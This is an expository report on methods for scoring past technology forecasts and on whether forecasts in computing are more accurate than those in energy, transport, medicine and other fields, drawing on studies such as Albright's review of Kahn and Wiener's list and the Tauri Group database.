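# How the accuracy of technology forecasts differs between computing, energy, transport, medicine and AI

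## How past forecasts are scored, and what counts as a field

A technology forecast is a claim about what a machine, material or process will be able to do, when it will arrive, or how fast people will take it up. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by the US National Research Council, uses a definition that covers all three. Governments, armies and companies have collected such forecasts in earnest since the Second World War. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so researchers can check which forecasts were right.

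The accuracy of technology forecasts seems to depend a good deal on the subject. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the list. The panel found about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but 50% or less in every other field, including transport and health. Perhaps computing is easier to foresee, but a gap like this can also result from how forecasts are scored, so this report examines scoring first.

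The 80% is a hit rate, the share of checked forecasts that came true under the study's own rule, and it can change considerably with that rule. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), the US Army scientists Kott and Perconti checked 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Their experts scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the scores averaged 0.76. If a score of at least one half counts as a hit, there are 66 hits, or 81%, but only 59, or 73%, if the score must be above one half. If a forecast only has to point towards a line of research that has made progress and is still active, 72 pass, or 89%.

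Anyone who scores old forecasts has to decide which statements are specific enough to test, what event would make each one true, how late that event can happen and still count, and who judges.

### Which statements get tested

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy Project, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents. All had a horizon of at least ten years, meaning the time between making the forecast and the date it refers to. Only eight were too vague or otherwise unfit to assess. The team could establish the outcomes of just 435 of the remaining 761 (57%) and dropped the rest for lack of time or good information. The study's hit rates therefore cover only forecasts whose outcomes the team could establish, which probably tilts the sample towards subjects with good official statistics. Population and similar forecasts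 make up 135 of the 435.

Scorers have to decide how to treat hedged forecasts. Mullins read "will", "likely" and "probably" as claims that something would happen, and excluded statements with "may", "could" or "perhaps" as not being forecasts. Kott and Perconti kept hedged statements but reworded them as flat assertions. For example, if a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they changed it to say that the technology would be available. Both choices are reasonable, but under the rewording a forecaster can be marked wrong for a claim they never fully made.

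Vague wording can also help a forecaster's score. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) revisited Albright's results and listed the four forecasts that the panel rated highest. One is for inexpensive, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local, but it gives neither a price nor a capacity. Another is for direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, which either exist or do not. Muehlhauser cites it as the sort of statement on which the panelists agreed most. They agreed least on items such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded a number of well-known futurists, found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score.

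### What has to happen for a forecast to come true

Whether a forecast counts as realised can depend on which stage of a technology it predicted. The stages are invention, when somebody first gets the technology to work; demonstration, when a working example performs under test; and deployment, when customers use it at scale. A first sale usually falls between demonstration and deployment. Mullins gives the example of a forecast of flying cars by 2010. If it said that flying cars would exist, Mullins counts it as realised (the event has happened, whether or not on time), because people had built them by then. If it said that they would be commonplace, it is still unrealised.

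The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses a much stricter definition in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He does not expect any American with enough money to be able to buy a flying car before 2036. He defines a flying car as one that drives on the road and also flies, whereas the machines now called flying cars are electric helicopters without wheels. Under a looser definition, flying cars had already arrived by 2010, so the two sides can disagree without either having a fact wrong.

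Kott and Perconti set a fairly low bar, counting a forecast as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, a complete system had passed its qualifying tests, was on sale, or was in operational use, even experimentally. They argue that adoption is a poor measure of military technology because armies often buy a weapon only when a war requires it, and that mixing adoption with technical readiness confuses engineering with politics. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project that they describe, instead forecasts the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, was more lenient than either and accepted predictions that were still being fulfilled, but fewer than half passed.

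The choice may affect some fields more than others. A program that works in a laboratory can reach customers quickly, while a new vehicle or power plant must first be certified and manufactured. If that is right, the fields will look more alike when forecasts are scored by the date of demonstration than by the date of deployment. Brooks avoids the problem by giving separate dates. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, his dates were no earlier than 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one.

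Terms can also change meaning between when a forecast is made and when it is checked. Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "self-driving car" originally meant any car that could run with no driver on board and no remote control, possibly one owned by a family. People now use the term for taxi services such as Waymo's, where remote staff can tell a stuck car what to do. Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. He now counts remotely assisted taxis as driverless, and still expects to be right.

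### How late is too late

Under a strict deadline, a forecast for 2000 fails if the event comes in 2001. That seems harsh on someone who wrote in 1967. The usual remedy is a success window, the span of years around the forecast date within which an event counts as a hit. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, and later Mullins, let the window extend 30% of the horizon on either side. If M is the year of the forecast, F the year it names and A the year of the event, the forecast is a hit when

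|A − F| ≤ 0.3 × (F − M).

A forecast made in 1990 that something will happen in 2000 has a ten-year horizon. It is a hit if the event happens within 30% of that horizon, or three years, of the predicted year, so between 1997 and 2003. The timing error is A − F, where A is the year the event happened and F is the predicted year. An event in 1998 has a timing error of −2 and is a hit. An event in 2005 has a timing error of +5, so the forecast is realised but still counts as a miss.

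A forecast can also miss because the technology it predicts already exists. A 1964 survey by RAND, the American research institute, predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket-type weapon by 1984. Mullins points out that the bazooka fits the description and had entered service in 1942, so the forecast missed by 42 years. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 236 were realised but only 152 were hits (the study's own tables differ by a few), so about 84 correctly predicted a development but got its timing wrong.

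The percentage rule favours fields whose forecasts look further ahead, because the window widens with the horizon, making a forecast more likely to be correct by chance. For a thirty-year horizon, the window is nine years on either side, or nineteen calendar years in all. Mullins calculated how often a random guess would succeed if the event were equally likely in any of 59 years. The success rate is 12% at a ten-year horizon and 32% at thirty years. The average over all horizons up to 36 years is 21%, rising to 33% if the window widens to plus or minus 50%.

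Scoring by deadline and scoring by window can give opposite results. For example, a forecaster in 1967 might have expected a technology by 2000. If it arrived in 1975, the forecast met the deadline but was far outside a 30% window, which runs from about 1990 to 2010. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast missed the deadline but was inside the window. If computing technologies tend to arrive earlier than forecast, computing forecasts will score better by deadline than by window.

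The 30% rule gives short-term forecasts little extra time. In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the AI industry that grades its own forecasts on its *Predictions* page, predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It marked the forecast a miss a year later, though the prediction has since come true. The 30% rule would have extended the one-year deadline by less than four months.

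Timing error can be measured only for events that have happened. Human hibernation, one of the worst-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list, has no timing error and would drop out of any average. A field in which most of the forecast technologies never arrived can therefore have a fairly low average error, based only on the few that did.

### Who judges

Albright had eight experts mark each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 ("Okay") or better. By that measure, about 45% of all the forecasts were accurate. Muehlhauser notes that the panelists differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had occurred. Kott and Perconti had between four and ten senior Army scientists assess each statement. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra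 weight to those who knew the subject best. This seems sensible, though it gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides who knows the subject best.

Forecasters who mark their own work tend to report better results. The futurist Andy Hines put his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim of 78% for himself. He also cites a much lower figure from Albright's panel. These were different sets of predictions, and some sets are easier than others, so the difference may not be due only to self-flattery. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% and attributes this mostly to very conservative predictions. Muehlhauser makes a related complaint that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely each item on the 1967 list was, so bold successes can't be distinguished from obvious ones.

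These hit rates leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti regard this as a profound limitation of their own study and of the literature. A field could score 80% on its published forecasts even if none of them predicted its most important invention.

### Where one field ends and another begins

Albright divided the hundred forecasts among nine fields: computers and communication, aerospace, defense, materials, lifestyle, the environment, transport and infrastructure, biotechnology and agriculture, and "Health and Humans", which covered medical forecasts. There is no field for energy or AI. A new medical treatment might belong under health or biotechnology, and satellite broadcasts to the home could be aerospace or communication. Fields average about eleven forecasts each, so moving one forecast can shift a field's hit rate by several percentage points.

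Mullins used broader fields (technology, economy, demographics, energy, environment, natural resources), so forecasts about computers and aircraft both count as technology. The finer labels within these fields can be odd. For example, the only outlier in the study's appendix whose dates match the bazooka's is labeled air transportation. Fye and colleagues treated autonomous or robotic technologies as a separate area from computers.

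Kott and Perconti sorted forecasts by military function, and admit that some did not fit neatly into any category. They put automated target recognition, which relies on sensors and software, in the category for weapons that strike targets out of sight, along with several guided munitions. Their comparison between "informational" and "physical" technologies therefore counts a fair amount of computing as physical.

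Driverless cars are hard to assign to a single field because they are both vehicles and robots, and were held back for years largely by a problem in AI. Brooks groups them with electric and flying cars, separately from robotics, AI and machine learning. Counting them as AI instead would change his record on AI, even though his predictions and their outcomes would stay the same.

### Forecasts of numbers

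The forecasts discussed so far are event forecasts, which claim that something will exist or happen by a date. Many other forecasts predict the value of a performance metric, an agreed measure of how good or cheap a technology is, such as cost per watt. Mullins gives the example of a forecast that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by 2005. They reached 36%. Scored as an event forecast, it missed, but the predicted value was off by four percentage points, or about 11% of the true value, an error many planners would accept.

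Numerical forecasts therefore need to be scored by how far they are from the outcome. The simplest measure is the percentage error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. It works well enough for quantities like electricity demand, which rarely change by a large factor. For a cost that falls many times over, it treats overestimates and underestimates unequally, since a forecast of twice the true cost is 100% too high while a forecast of half the true cost is only 50% too low. The usual fix is to take the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome, which makes the two errors the same size.

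Measuring a forecast's error as a percentage or in years can change which technology seems easier to forecast. If a quantity doubles every two years, as some measures of computing power have done, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only about two years. If a quantity improves by 1% a year, a forecast that overshoots by 10% is off by nearly a decade. The slower technology therefore seems much easier to forecast by percentage error, but harder by timing error.

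## Published lists of predictions, judged field by field

Much of the belief that computing is easier to forecast than other fields goes back to Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred predicted innovations. The list appeared in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which drew together about five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, yet they sorted possible innovations by likelihood. Besides their main list of a hundred, they listed 25 that were less likely but important, and ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000 and perhaps not at all. Muehlhauser reads the disclaimer as applying to the book's broad scenarios and treats the hundred as real forecasts, which seems right. Albright's panel judged only the hundred.

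### How the panel marked the list

Albright's eight judges came from industry and universities, had experience in a range of sciences, and worked independently. They rated each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 ("Okay") meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 ("Not Yet") meant a prediction that might still come true. A 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?") meant the prediction had failed.

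The pass mark, an average of 2 or lower, is strict enough that one judge can fail an item. If seven judges mark an item "Okay" and one marks it "Not Yet", the average is 17/8, or about 2.1, so the item fails even though seven of the eight judges think it has happened. But if four judges mark an item "Bingo" and four mark it "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2, so the item passes even though half the panel thinks it hasn't happened.

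Items that some judges found remarkable had a considerable advantage over items that merely came true. The panel worked around the end of the internet boom and may have found the computing forecasts more remarkable than the others. Muehlhauser points out that averaging marks of this kind is technically improper, since the gap between "Bingo" and "Okay" needn't equal the gap between "Okay" and "Not Yet", but guesses that it made little difference to the overall results. That is probably right for the list as a whole, but a few borderline cases could matter in a field of a dozen items.

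The panel's overall total of about 45% is fairly close to the result Hines, a former colleague of Albright, got when he graded the hundred items alone. Trying to be a tough grader, he found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close, for a combined 74%. Hines gives no split by field, so we can't tell whether most of his near misses lay outside computing. If they did, forecasts in the other fields were largely late or partly right rather than simply wrong. Mullins also took forecasts from *The Year 2000* and applied the 30% window to them.

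### How large computing's lead is

Albright's summary of the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* gives computing's accuracy as about 80%, but only an upper limit of about 50% for the other eight fields. It omits the number of forecasts in each field, so their combined accuracy can only be roughly estimated from the overall total of 45 accurate forecasts out of 100. If computing had 11 forecasts, its share under an even split, about nine were accurate, leaving 36 accurate out of the other 89, or 40%. If computing had 20, about 16 were accurate, leaving 29 out of 80, or 36%. Either way, computing forecasts came true about twice as often as the others.

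With so few items, though, luck could account for much of this. Nine successes out of 11 is a hit rate of 82%, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 52% to 95%. For five successes out of 11, a good result for any other field on the list, the interval is 21% to 72%. The two intervals overlap, so the list can't firmly establish which of any two fields, such as computing and transport, is easier to forecast.

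Comparing computing with all the other fields combined is a better test. Suppose field made no difference, and 11 forecasts were drawn at random from a hundred of which 45 were accurate. The chance that nine or more would be accurate is about 1%. With nine fields, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is about 9%. Someone who expected computing to win before seeing the results can fairly use the 1%, but someone who noticed it afterwards should use something closer to the 9%. The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on how many computing forecasts there were. If there were 20, with 16 accurate, the chance for one field would fall below one in a thousand, and luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

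These calculations also treat each forecast as an independent trial, so the intervals above understate the uncertainty. Kahn and Wiener listed human hibernation twice, once for hours or days and once for months or years, and both versions were among the four worst-rated items on the list. A field that contains both gets two misses for what is nearly one mistake. The reverse probably happened in computing, where many forecasts depended on electronics getting cheaper and faster and so would tend to come true together.

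Kott and Perconti call Albright's study unique at its 33-year horizon, and could name only one other publication with accuracy data for horizons over 25 years. For forecasts a generation ahead, the 80% figure is therefore based mostly on one list and eight judges. It would help to have the same exercise repeated on a different list from the same period.

### Vague items and safe bets

The computing forecasts might have scored well because their authors worded them more loosely, or because they were safer bets to begin with.

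The four best-rated items were loosely worded. They were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple applications for lasers and masers (the microwave forerunners of lasers). "Pervasive" has no number attached. The laser item mentions sensing, measuring, communication, cutting, welding, power transmission, illumination and weapons, but it predicts only "multiple applications", so two or three successes would have been enough.

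But the worst-rated items weren't much more precise. One was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, for generating power, for creating high temperatures and pressures, or as a source of neutrons. Any one of these uses would have satisfied it, yet it was still rated near the bottom. The item on short-term human hibernation specifies neither a number of people nor a purpose. Of the four worst items, only ground-based missile defence had demanding wording, since the system had to be both inexpensive and reasonably effective. Loose wording probably helped some computing items, but these eight items give little reason to think it caused the whole gap. A proper test would have judges rate all hundred items for precision, without knowing the outcomes, and then compare the fields.

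The safe-bet explanation is more plausible. Businesses already used computers in 1967, lasers already worked, and satellites already relayed television signals, so three of the four best-rated forecasts were about the spread of something that existed. Nobody had put a person into hibernation even for a day. A computing list with more technologies that already worked would score better even if computing were no more predictable than medicine at the same stage of development. Comparing forecasts that started from the same stage would probably shrink the gap, though it's hard to guess by how much.

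Kahn and Wiener's confidence is some evidence against this explanation. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. He cites their second list, of 25 less likely innovations, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the hundred were all more likely than the 25, each of the hundred must have had a probability above 83%.

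That reading may be too literal, because the two lists could overlap a little and agreeing that something is very likely isn't the same as counting on it. Muehlhauser considers a weaker reading, in which "great likelihood" means anything from 65% to 90%. Even at 65%, 90 innovations would give about 59 successes, well above the 45 or so that the panel found. On the literal reading, the overconfidence is extreme. Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people who claimed to be 90% sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions were right 70% to 80% of the time.

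About 80% of the computing forecasts came true, which is close to what Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. Forecasts in the other fields came true about 40% of the time, half as often as expected. If the computing items had been obviously safer in 1967, Kahn and Wiener could have moved more of the transport and medical items from the list of a hundred to the list of 25, but they didn't. Albright argues that steady trends in the cost and capability of computing were apparent at the time and made accurate forecasts possible. If so, Kahn and Wiener don't seem to have been any more confident in their computing forecasts because of those trends.

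### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

Wise's study covers predictions Americans made between 1890 and 1940, when computing hardly existed as a field, so it can't directly confirm or refute Albright's result. Wise mainly compares kinds of forecaster and kinds of statement, but these comparisons affect how much to trust a ranking of fields.

Forecasters' knowledge of their subject is unlikely to explain much of computing's lead if Wise's findings also hold for later forecasts. Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Whether this holds for later forecasts is uncertain, because forecasters in 1967 could use measured trends that few people had in 1900.

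Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same. A conservative forecast therefore isn't necessarily a safe one, especially in a field that is changing quickly.

Wise's most useful result for comparing fields is that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than they predicted the technology itself. A field whose forecasts are mostly about what engineers will build will therefore tend to look more predictable than one whose forecasts are mostly about how people will live with technology, even if its inventions are no easier to foresee. Kahn and Wiener's list mixes the two kinds of forecast, with a "Lifestyle" field alongside fields such as materials and defence. However, one of its best-rated forecasts, that businesses would use computers pervasively, was about use.

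*Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reaches a similar view, presented as impressions from reading many old predictions. Futurists did fairly well at predicting what would be technically feasible, but they were often too optimistic about dates and had little ability to predict social consequences or which working prototypes would sell. A commenter adds an example from transport. People proposed airships in the late seventeenth century, an inventor flew one in the mid-nineteenth, and factories were mass-producing them just before the First World War. But according to the commenter, nearly all the predictions of what airships would do were wrong. They couldn't capture cities or sink navies, and they were no use as fighters.

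According to the same commenter, Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits* finds that most predictions are wrong regardless of technical field. That would contradict Albright, but it deserves little weight because it is a second-hand summary with no count to support it.

### *Technology Review*'s breakthroughs and their sales

If commercial success is especially hard to foresee, forecasts scored by sales should have low hit rates. Funk (2017) scored forecasts this way in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, using the breakthrough technologies named by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. The magazine named ten in 2001 and ten more each year from 2003. Its editors chose them after talking to experts, and expected them to have a profound impact soon on the economy and on how people live and work. Funk looked up the market size for each of the forty picks from 2001, 2003,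 2004 and 2005, mostly for 2015, in summaries of market research reports.

Only four of the forty technologies had sales above $10 billion. Data mining, which Funk looked up as "big data", had passed $100 billion. Power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage were each between $10 billion and $50 billion. Fourteen had sales below $100 million, and Funk excluded seven as too vague or broad to have a measurable market.

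Funk sorts the picks by sales, not by field. The table below groups them by field, using Funk's sales figures. Some placements are debatable, such as microfluidics (handling tiny amounts of liquid on a chip), which could go under biology.

| Subject | Picks | Over $10bn | $1–10bn | $100m–1bn | Under $100m | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, data and networks | 14 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
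| Biology and medicine | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Chips, materials and instruments | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Energy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

How far this supports Albright depends on what counts as "computers and communication". Of the ten software picks with a measurable market, six had sales above $1 billion, compared with three of the nine in biology and medicine. But the field would normally include many of the chips and optical components too. If that whole row is added to software, eight of 21 picks pass $1 billion, or 38%, which is only slightly above the 33% for biology and medicine.

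The ranking of fields also depends on the sales threshold. At $10 billion, the combined computing group has three successes and biology has none. At $100 million, which roughly tests whether customers buy the technology at all, biology has six successes out of nine (67%) and the combined group has 12 out of 21 (57%). Software alone does best at every threshold, with eight successes out of ten at $100 million. With nine or ten picks in a group, one or two different outcomes would be enough to change most of these comparisons.

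The list has too few energy picks to give a success rate. Nano solar cells had sales below $100 million. Power grid control succeeded, and Funk, who searched for it as "smart grids", credits faster and cheaper internet service, so this energy success depended on an improvement in computing. None of the forty picks is a new kind of vehicle, so the list offers no evidence about transport.

A sales test favours some fields for reasons that have little to do with foresight. An instrument for research laboratories, such as the magnetic-resonance force microscope on the 2005 list, can work exactly as its inventors hoped and still have a tiny market. Consumer electronics and business software have enormous markets, so a moderately successful product can exceed $1 billion in sales. The test also favours products that have had longer to sell. Six of the ten picks from 2001 had sales above $1 billion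 by about 2015, but none of the 2005 picks did. Funk argues that ten to fifteen years is long enough, because a forecast that takes longer to come true is of little use for planning research. That is a fair point, but the cutoff penalises fields whose products take longer to reach customers. Even natural language processing, a software pick from 2001, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion, and that market has grown a great deal since.

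Funk concludes that the magazine did much worse than Kahn and Wiener, with 10% of its picks succeeding against more than 40% of theirs. But Albright's judges counted a Kahn and Wiener forecast as a success if the innovation had arrived, while Funk required an innovation to be earning more than $10 billion a year. With a threshold of $1 billion, 12 of the magazine's 40 picks succeeded, or 30%, and the rate is 36% without the seven vague picks. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts also had 33 years to come true. The magazine's editors may still have been worse forecasters, but the difference is much smaller than Funk's comparison suggests.

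Funk also looked for technologies that the magazine had missed, which Albright did not do for the 1967 list. Funk searched the business press for products that came to market after 2003 and had sales above $10 billion by 2015. The magazine had never picked any of the eight that turned up:

- smartphones ($400 billion)
- cloud computing ($175 billion)
- the Internet of Things, meaning everyday devices with network connections ($130 billion)
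- tablet computers ($60 billion)
- social networking ($24 billion)
- financial technology ($20 billion)
- e-books ($14.5 billion in the United States alone)
- wearable computing ($14 billion)

A lenient judge could give the magazine's editors partial credit for two of these misses, both picked in 2003. One was grid computing, which pools the power of many linked computers and is a forerunner of cloud computing. The other was wireless sensor networks, and the Internet of Things depends on cheap wireless sensors.

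All eight technologies that the magazine missed belong to computing and communications. Funk doesn't claim the list is complete, and a search of medical journals might have found large medical markets that the magazine also missed. But of the 11 computing technologies in the study that passed $10 billion, the editors named three.

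## Databases of dated forecasts and their results by field

A single book or magazine list contains too few forecasts in each field to compare fields reliably, and they all come from the same small group of authors. One remedy is to collect dated forecasts from hundreds of documents and score them all by the same rule. The most ambitious attempt began in 2011, when the US Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering hired the Tauri Group, an analysis company, to measure the accuracy of past technology forecasts. The department wanted a baseline to compare new forecasting methods against. The company later became Bryce Space and Technology, and Carie Mullins, whose 2018 study is discussed above, also worked on the earlier rounds.

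### The Tauri Group's database

In the first round, the team verified the outcomes of 310 forecasts, and Fye and colleagues published the analysis in 2013. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts in the second round, in 2012, extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, which came from universities, industry, governments and other public sources. They considered 2,092 specific enough to assess and established the outcomes of 1,055.

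The analysts also recorded nine attributes of each forecast that might affect its accuracy: the forecasting method, the horizon, the technology area, the type of prediction, the technology's maturity and complexity, the type of publication, where the forecast came from, and which region it was about.

Fye and colleagues reported that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, but the effect of technology area was not statistically significant. Of the nine attributes, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

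Both can be true if computing's lead was too small to rule out luck. The paper's abstract doesn't give hit rates by area, so the numbers in this example are invented. If 40 of the 310 forecasts were about computers and robots, 45% of them might have been hits, compared with 33% of the rest. Even if the areas were equally easy to forecast, a gap of at least twelve percentage points would turn up about 13% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that probability is below 5%.

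Another possibility is that computing forecasters used better methods. Suppose that forecasts from numerical trends come true 50% of the time in every field, and all other forecasts 30% of the time. If three-quarters of computing forecasts used trends, but only a quarter of those in other fields did, computing would score 45% and the other fields 35%, even though the field itself had no effect. But Fye and colleagues describe computing's lead as "an observation not explained by the data set", and since they had recorded the method and horizon of every forecast, they would probably have noticed if these accounted for it. The more likely explanation is therefore that computing's lead is modest and might be luck.

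Even if forecasting method explained all of computing's lead in accuracy, computing might still be easier to forecast, because people can extrapolate a trend only where somebody has measured it. If computing has more long series of measurements than transport or medicine, its forecasters will use trend methods more often for that reason. A statistical test that adjusts for method would then remove part of the effect of field that it was meant to measure.

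The larger database could have shown whether computing's lead was due to chance. With 1,055 forecasts in the same proportions, a twelve-point lead would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. New Space Economy reports that method and horizon again mattered more than most other attributes, which fits a smaller lead for computing. It also reports that the analysts couldn't build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes.

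### The 2018 extension

For the 2018 study, Mullins applied the same approach to forecasts made at least ten years ahead and added subjects outside technology. The table gives the hits in each field under the 30% window. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the underlying hit rate, calculated from the counts.

| Field | Hits | Verified forecasts | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
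| Demographics | 56 | 135 | 41% | 34–50% |
| Natural resources | 10 | 25 | 40% | 23–59% |
| Technology | 47 | 128 | 37% | 29–45% |
| Energy | 10 | 32 | 31% | 18–49% |
| Environment | 7 | 24 | 29% | 15–49% |
| Economy | 17 | 91 | 19% | 12–28% |

Technology forecasts did slightly better than energy forecasts, but the interval for energy contains the entire interval for technology. If the two fields were equally easy to forecast, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. Researchers would need about 1,200 verified forecasts in each field to reliably detect a true difference of this size, and Mullins had 32 for energy. On these figures, technology could be much easier to forecast than energy, or somewhat harder.

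The economy is the only field whose hit rate clearly differs from those of other fields. Mullins compared pairs of fields by calculating the probability of a gap as large as the actual one if the underlying hit rates were equal. This probability was 0.0001 for demographics against the economy, 0.02 for natural resources against the economy, and 0.23 for demographics against technology.

The economic forecasts had a hit rate of 19%, compared with about 35% for the whole database. The choice of forecasting method explains almost none of this shortfall, although Mullins suggests it may have contributed. About 53% of the economic forecasts came from "gaming and scenarios", in which forecasters work through possible futures, 37% from models, and 10% from numerical trends. Across all fields, these methods had hit rates of 30%, 38% and 48% respectively. At those rates, the economic forecasts would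 have scored about 35%, the same as the database average.

### Fields, methods and documents

Forecasting method seems to matter more than field when we compare two NASA reports on space from the 1970s. *Outlook for Space* extrapolated numerical trends, and 19 of its 28 verified forecasts were correct (68%). *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980–2000* described trends in words, and 15 of its 37 verified forecasts were correct (41%). This gap of 27 points is about five times the gap between technology and energy forecasts.

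Method may not explain all of that gap. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large about one time in twenty. The verifiers also had to interpret every forecast in *Outlook for Space* to some extent, and 79% needed what Mullins calls moderate interpretation. In the other report, 30% needed none. Interpreting a forecast gives verifiers more room to find an event that matches it, although they could also wrongly judge a correct forecast to have failed.

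The NASA reports also raise technology's overall score considerably. If all 65 of their verified forecasts count as technology, as their subject suggests, they make up half of the field's forecasts and 34 of its 47 hits. The other 63 technology forecasts then have only 13 hits, or 21%, which would put technology about ten points behind energy.

Energy's score has a similar problem because its 32 forecasts came from only three documents. One of the study's 16 documents, *Energy: Global Prospects 1985–2000*, used scenarios and had five hits out of 15. The hit rate for energy (31%) is almost the same as for scenarios (30%), so energy's slightly lower score may reflect the forecasting method or just noise.

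The comparison of methods has the same weakness. Mullins concludes that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion, which had only ten hits in 61 forecasts, but 60 of those 61 came from RAND's 1964 survey. About a quarter of the expert forecasts also looked more than 35 years ahead, and all of those failed. All 37 forecasts from qualitative trends came from the second NASA report. The accuracy of numerical trend forecasts varied between documents: it was 68% for *Outlook for Space*, 43% for a United Nations report on urban and rural population, and 20% for a UN report on agriculture.

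Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. The finding about experts reversed in the 2018 sample. After Mullins removed the outliers, 19 of the 58 expert forecasts (33%) had come true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 from numerical trends (67%). The reversal is probably due more to the RAND survey than to any change in experts' abilities.

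The effect of horizon also differed between the two studies. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 38% to 39% for forecasts with horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% for longer ones. In the 2018 study, 37% of long-term technology forecasts succeeded, although the same company applied the same 30% window. Open Philanthropy had selected the documents for the 2018 study, partly for analytical rigour, and the earlier team had excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers. The choice of documents seems to have moved the hit rate for long-term technology forecasts by more than 20 points, more than most of the gaps between fields.

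The 2018 database also includes Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, with 12 hits out of 32 verified forecasts, or 38%. This is a little below the 45% that Albright's panel gave their list of a hundred innovations, but the two figures cover different statements because Mullins also took forecasts about population and the labour force from the book. Three of these came true more than 30 years early. One population forecast for 2000 came true in 1965, two years before the book came out, and two labour force forecasts for 2000 came true in 1968 and 1969. The 38% therefore can't confirm or refute Albright's finding about computing.

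### Forecasts with unknown outcomes

In Mullins, 326 of the 761 assessable forecasts have no verified outcome. The overall hit rate would be 20% if all of them had missed and 63% if all had hit. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the hit rates of most fields lie well inside that range, so the order of the fields could change if the kinds of forecasts that went unverified differed even moderately between them. In the 2012 database, about half of the assessable forecasts had no verified outcome.

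Verifiers probably found some fields easier to check than others, which makes the missing forecasts matter more. The team normally required two independent sources but accepted one when a single body was the authority on the data. It did so for 67 forecasts, mostly about demographics, the field with the highest hit rate.

Hit rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often a random guess would succeed. Mullins puts that rate at 21% and concludes that all seven forecasting methods beat it, but the test can't support that conclusion for every method. It assumed that a method was at least as good as guessing, and rejected this only if the method's hit rate was too low to be plausibly due to chance. Expert opinion had ten hits out of 58, or 17%, which is worse than guessing. The probability of a result that low was 0.302, too high to reject the assumption, so Mullins counted expert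 opinion as better than guessing. But failing to show that experts are worse than guessing is not evidence that they are better. An appendix to the same study gives expert opinion nine hits out of 61 and a probability of 0.04, which would be low enough to reject the assumption at the usual threshold.

It is fairer to reverse the test and assume that a method is no better than guessing. Numerical trends, qualitative trends, models and scenarios all do well enough to reject that assumption, as each would have less than a 1% chance of doing at least as well by guessing. The seven forecasts that combined several methods were all hits, which is also enough to reject it, but they came from a single report on agriculture. Expert opinion and "source analysis", which had one hit out of eight, don't do well enough to reject it.

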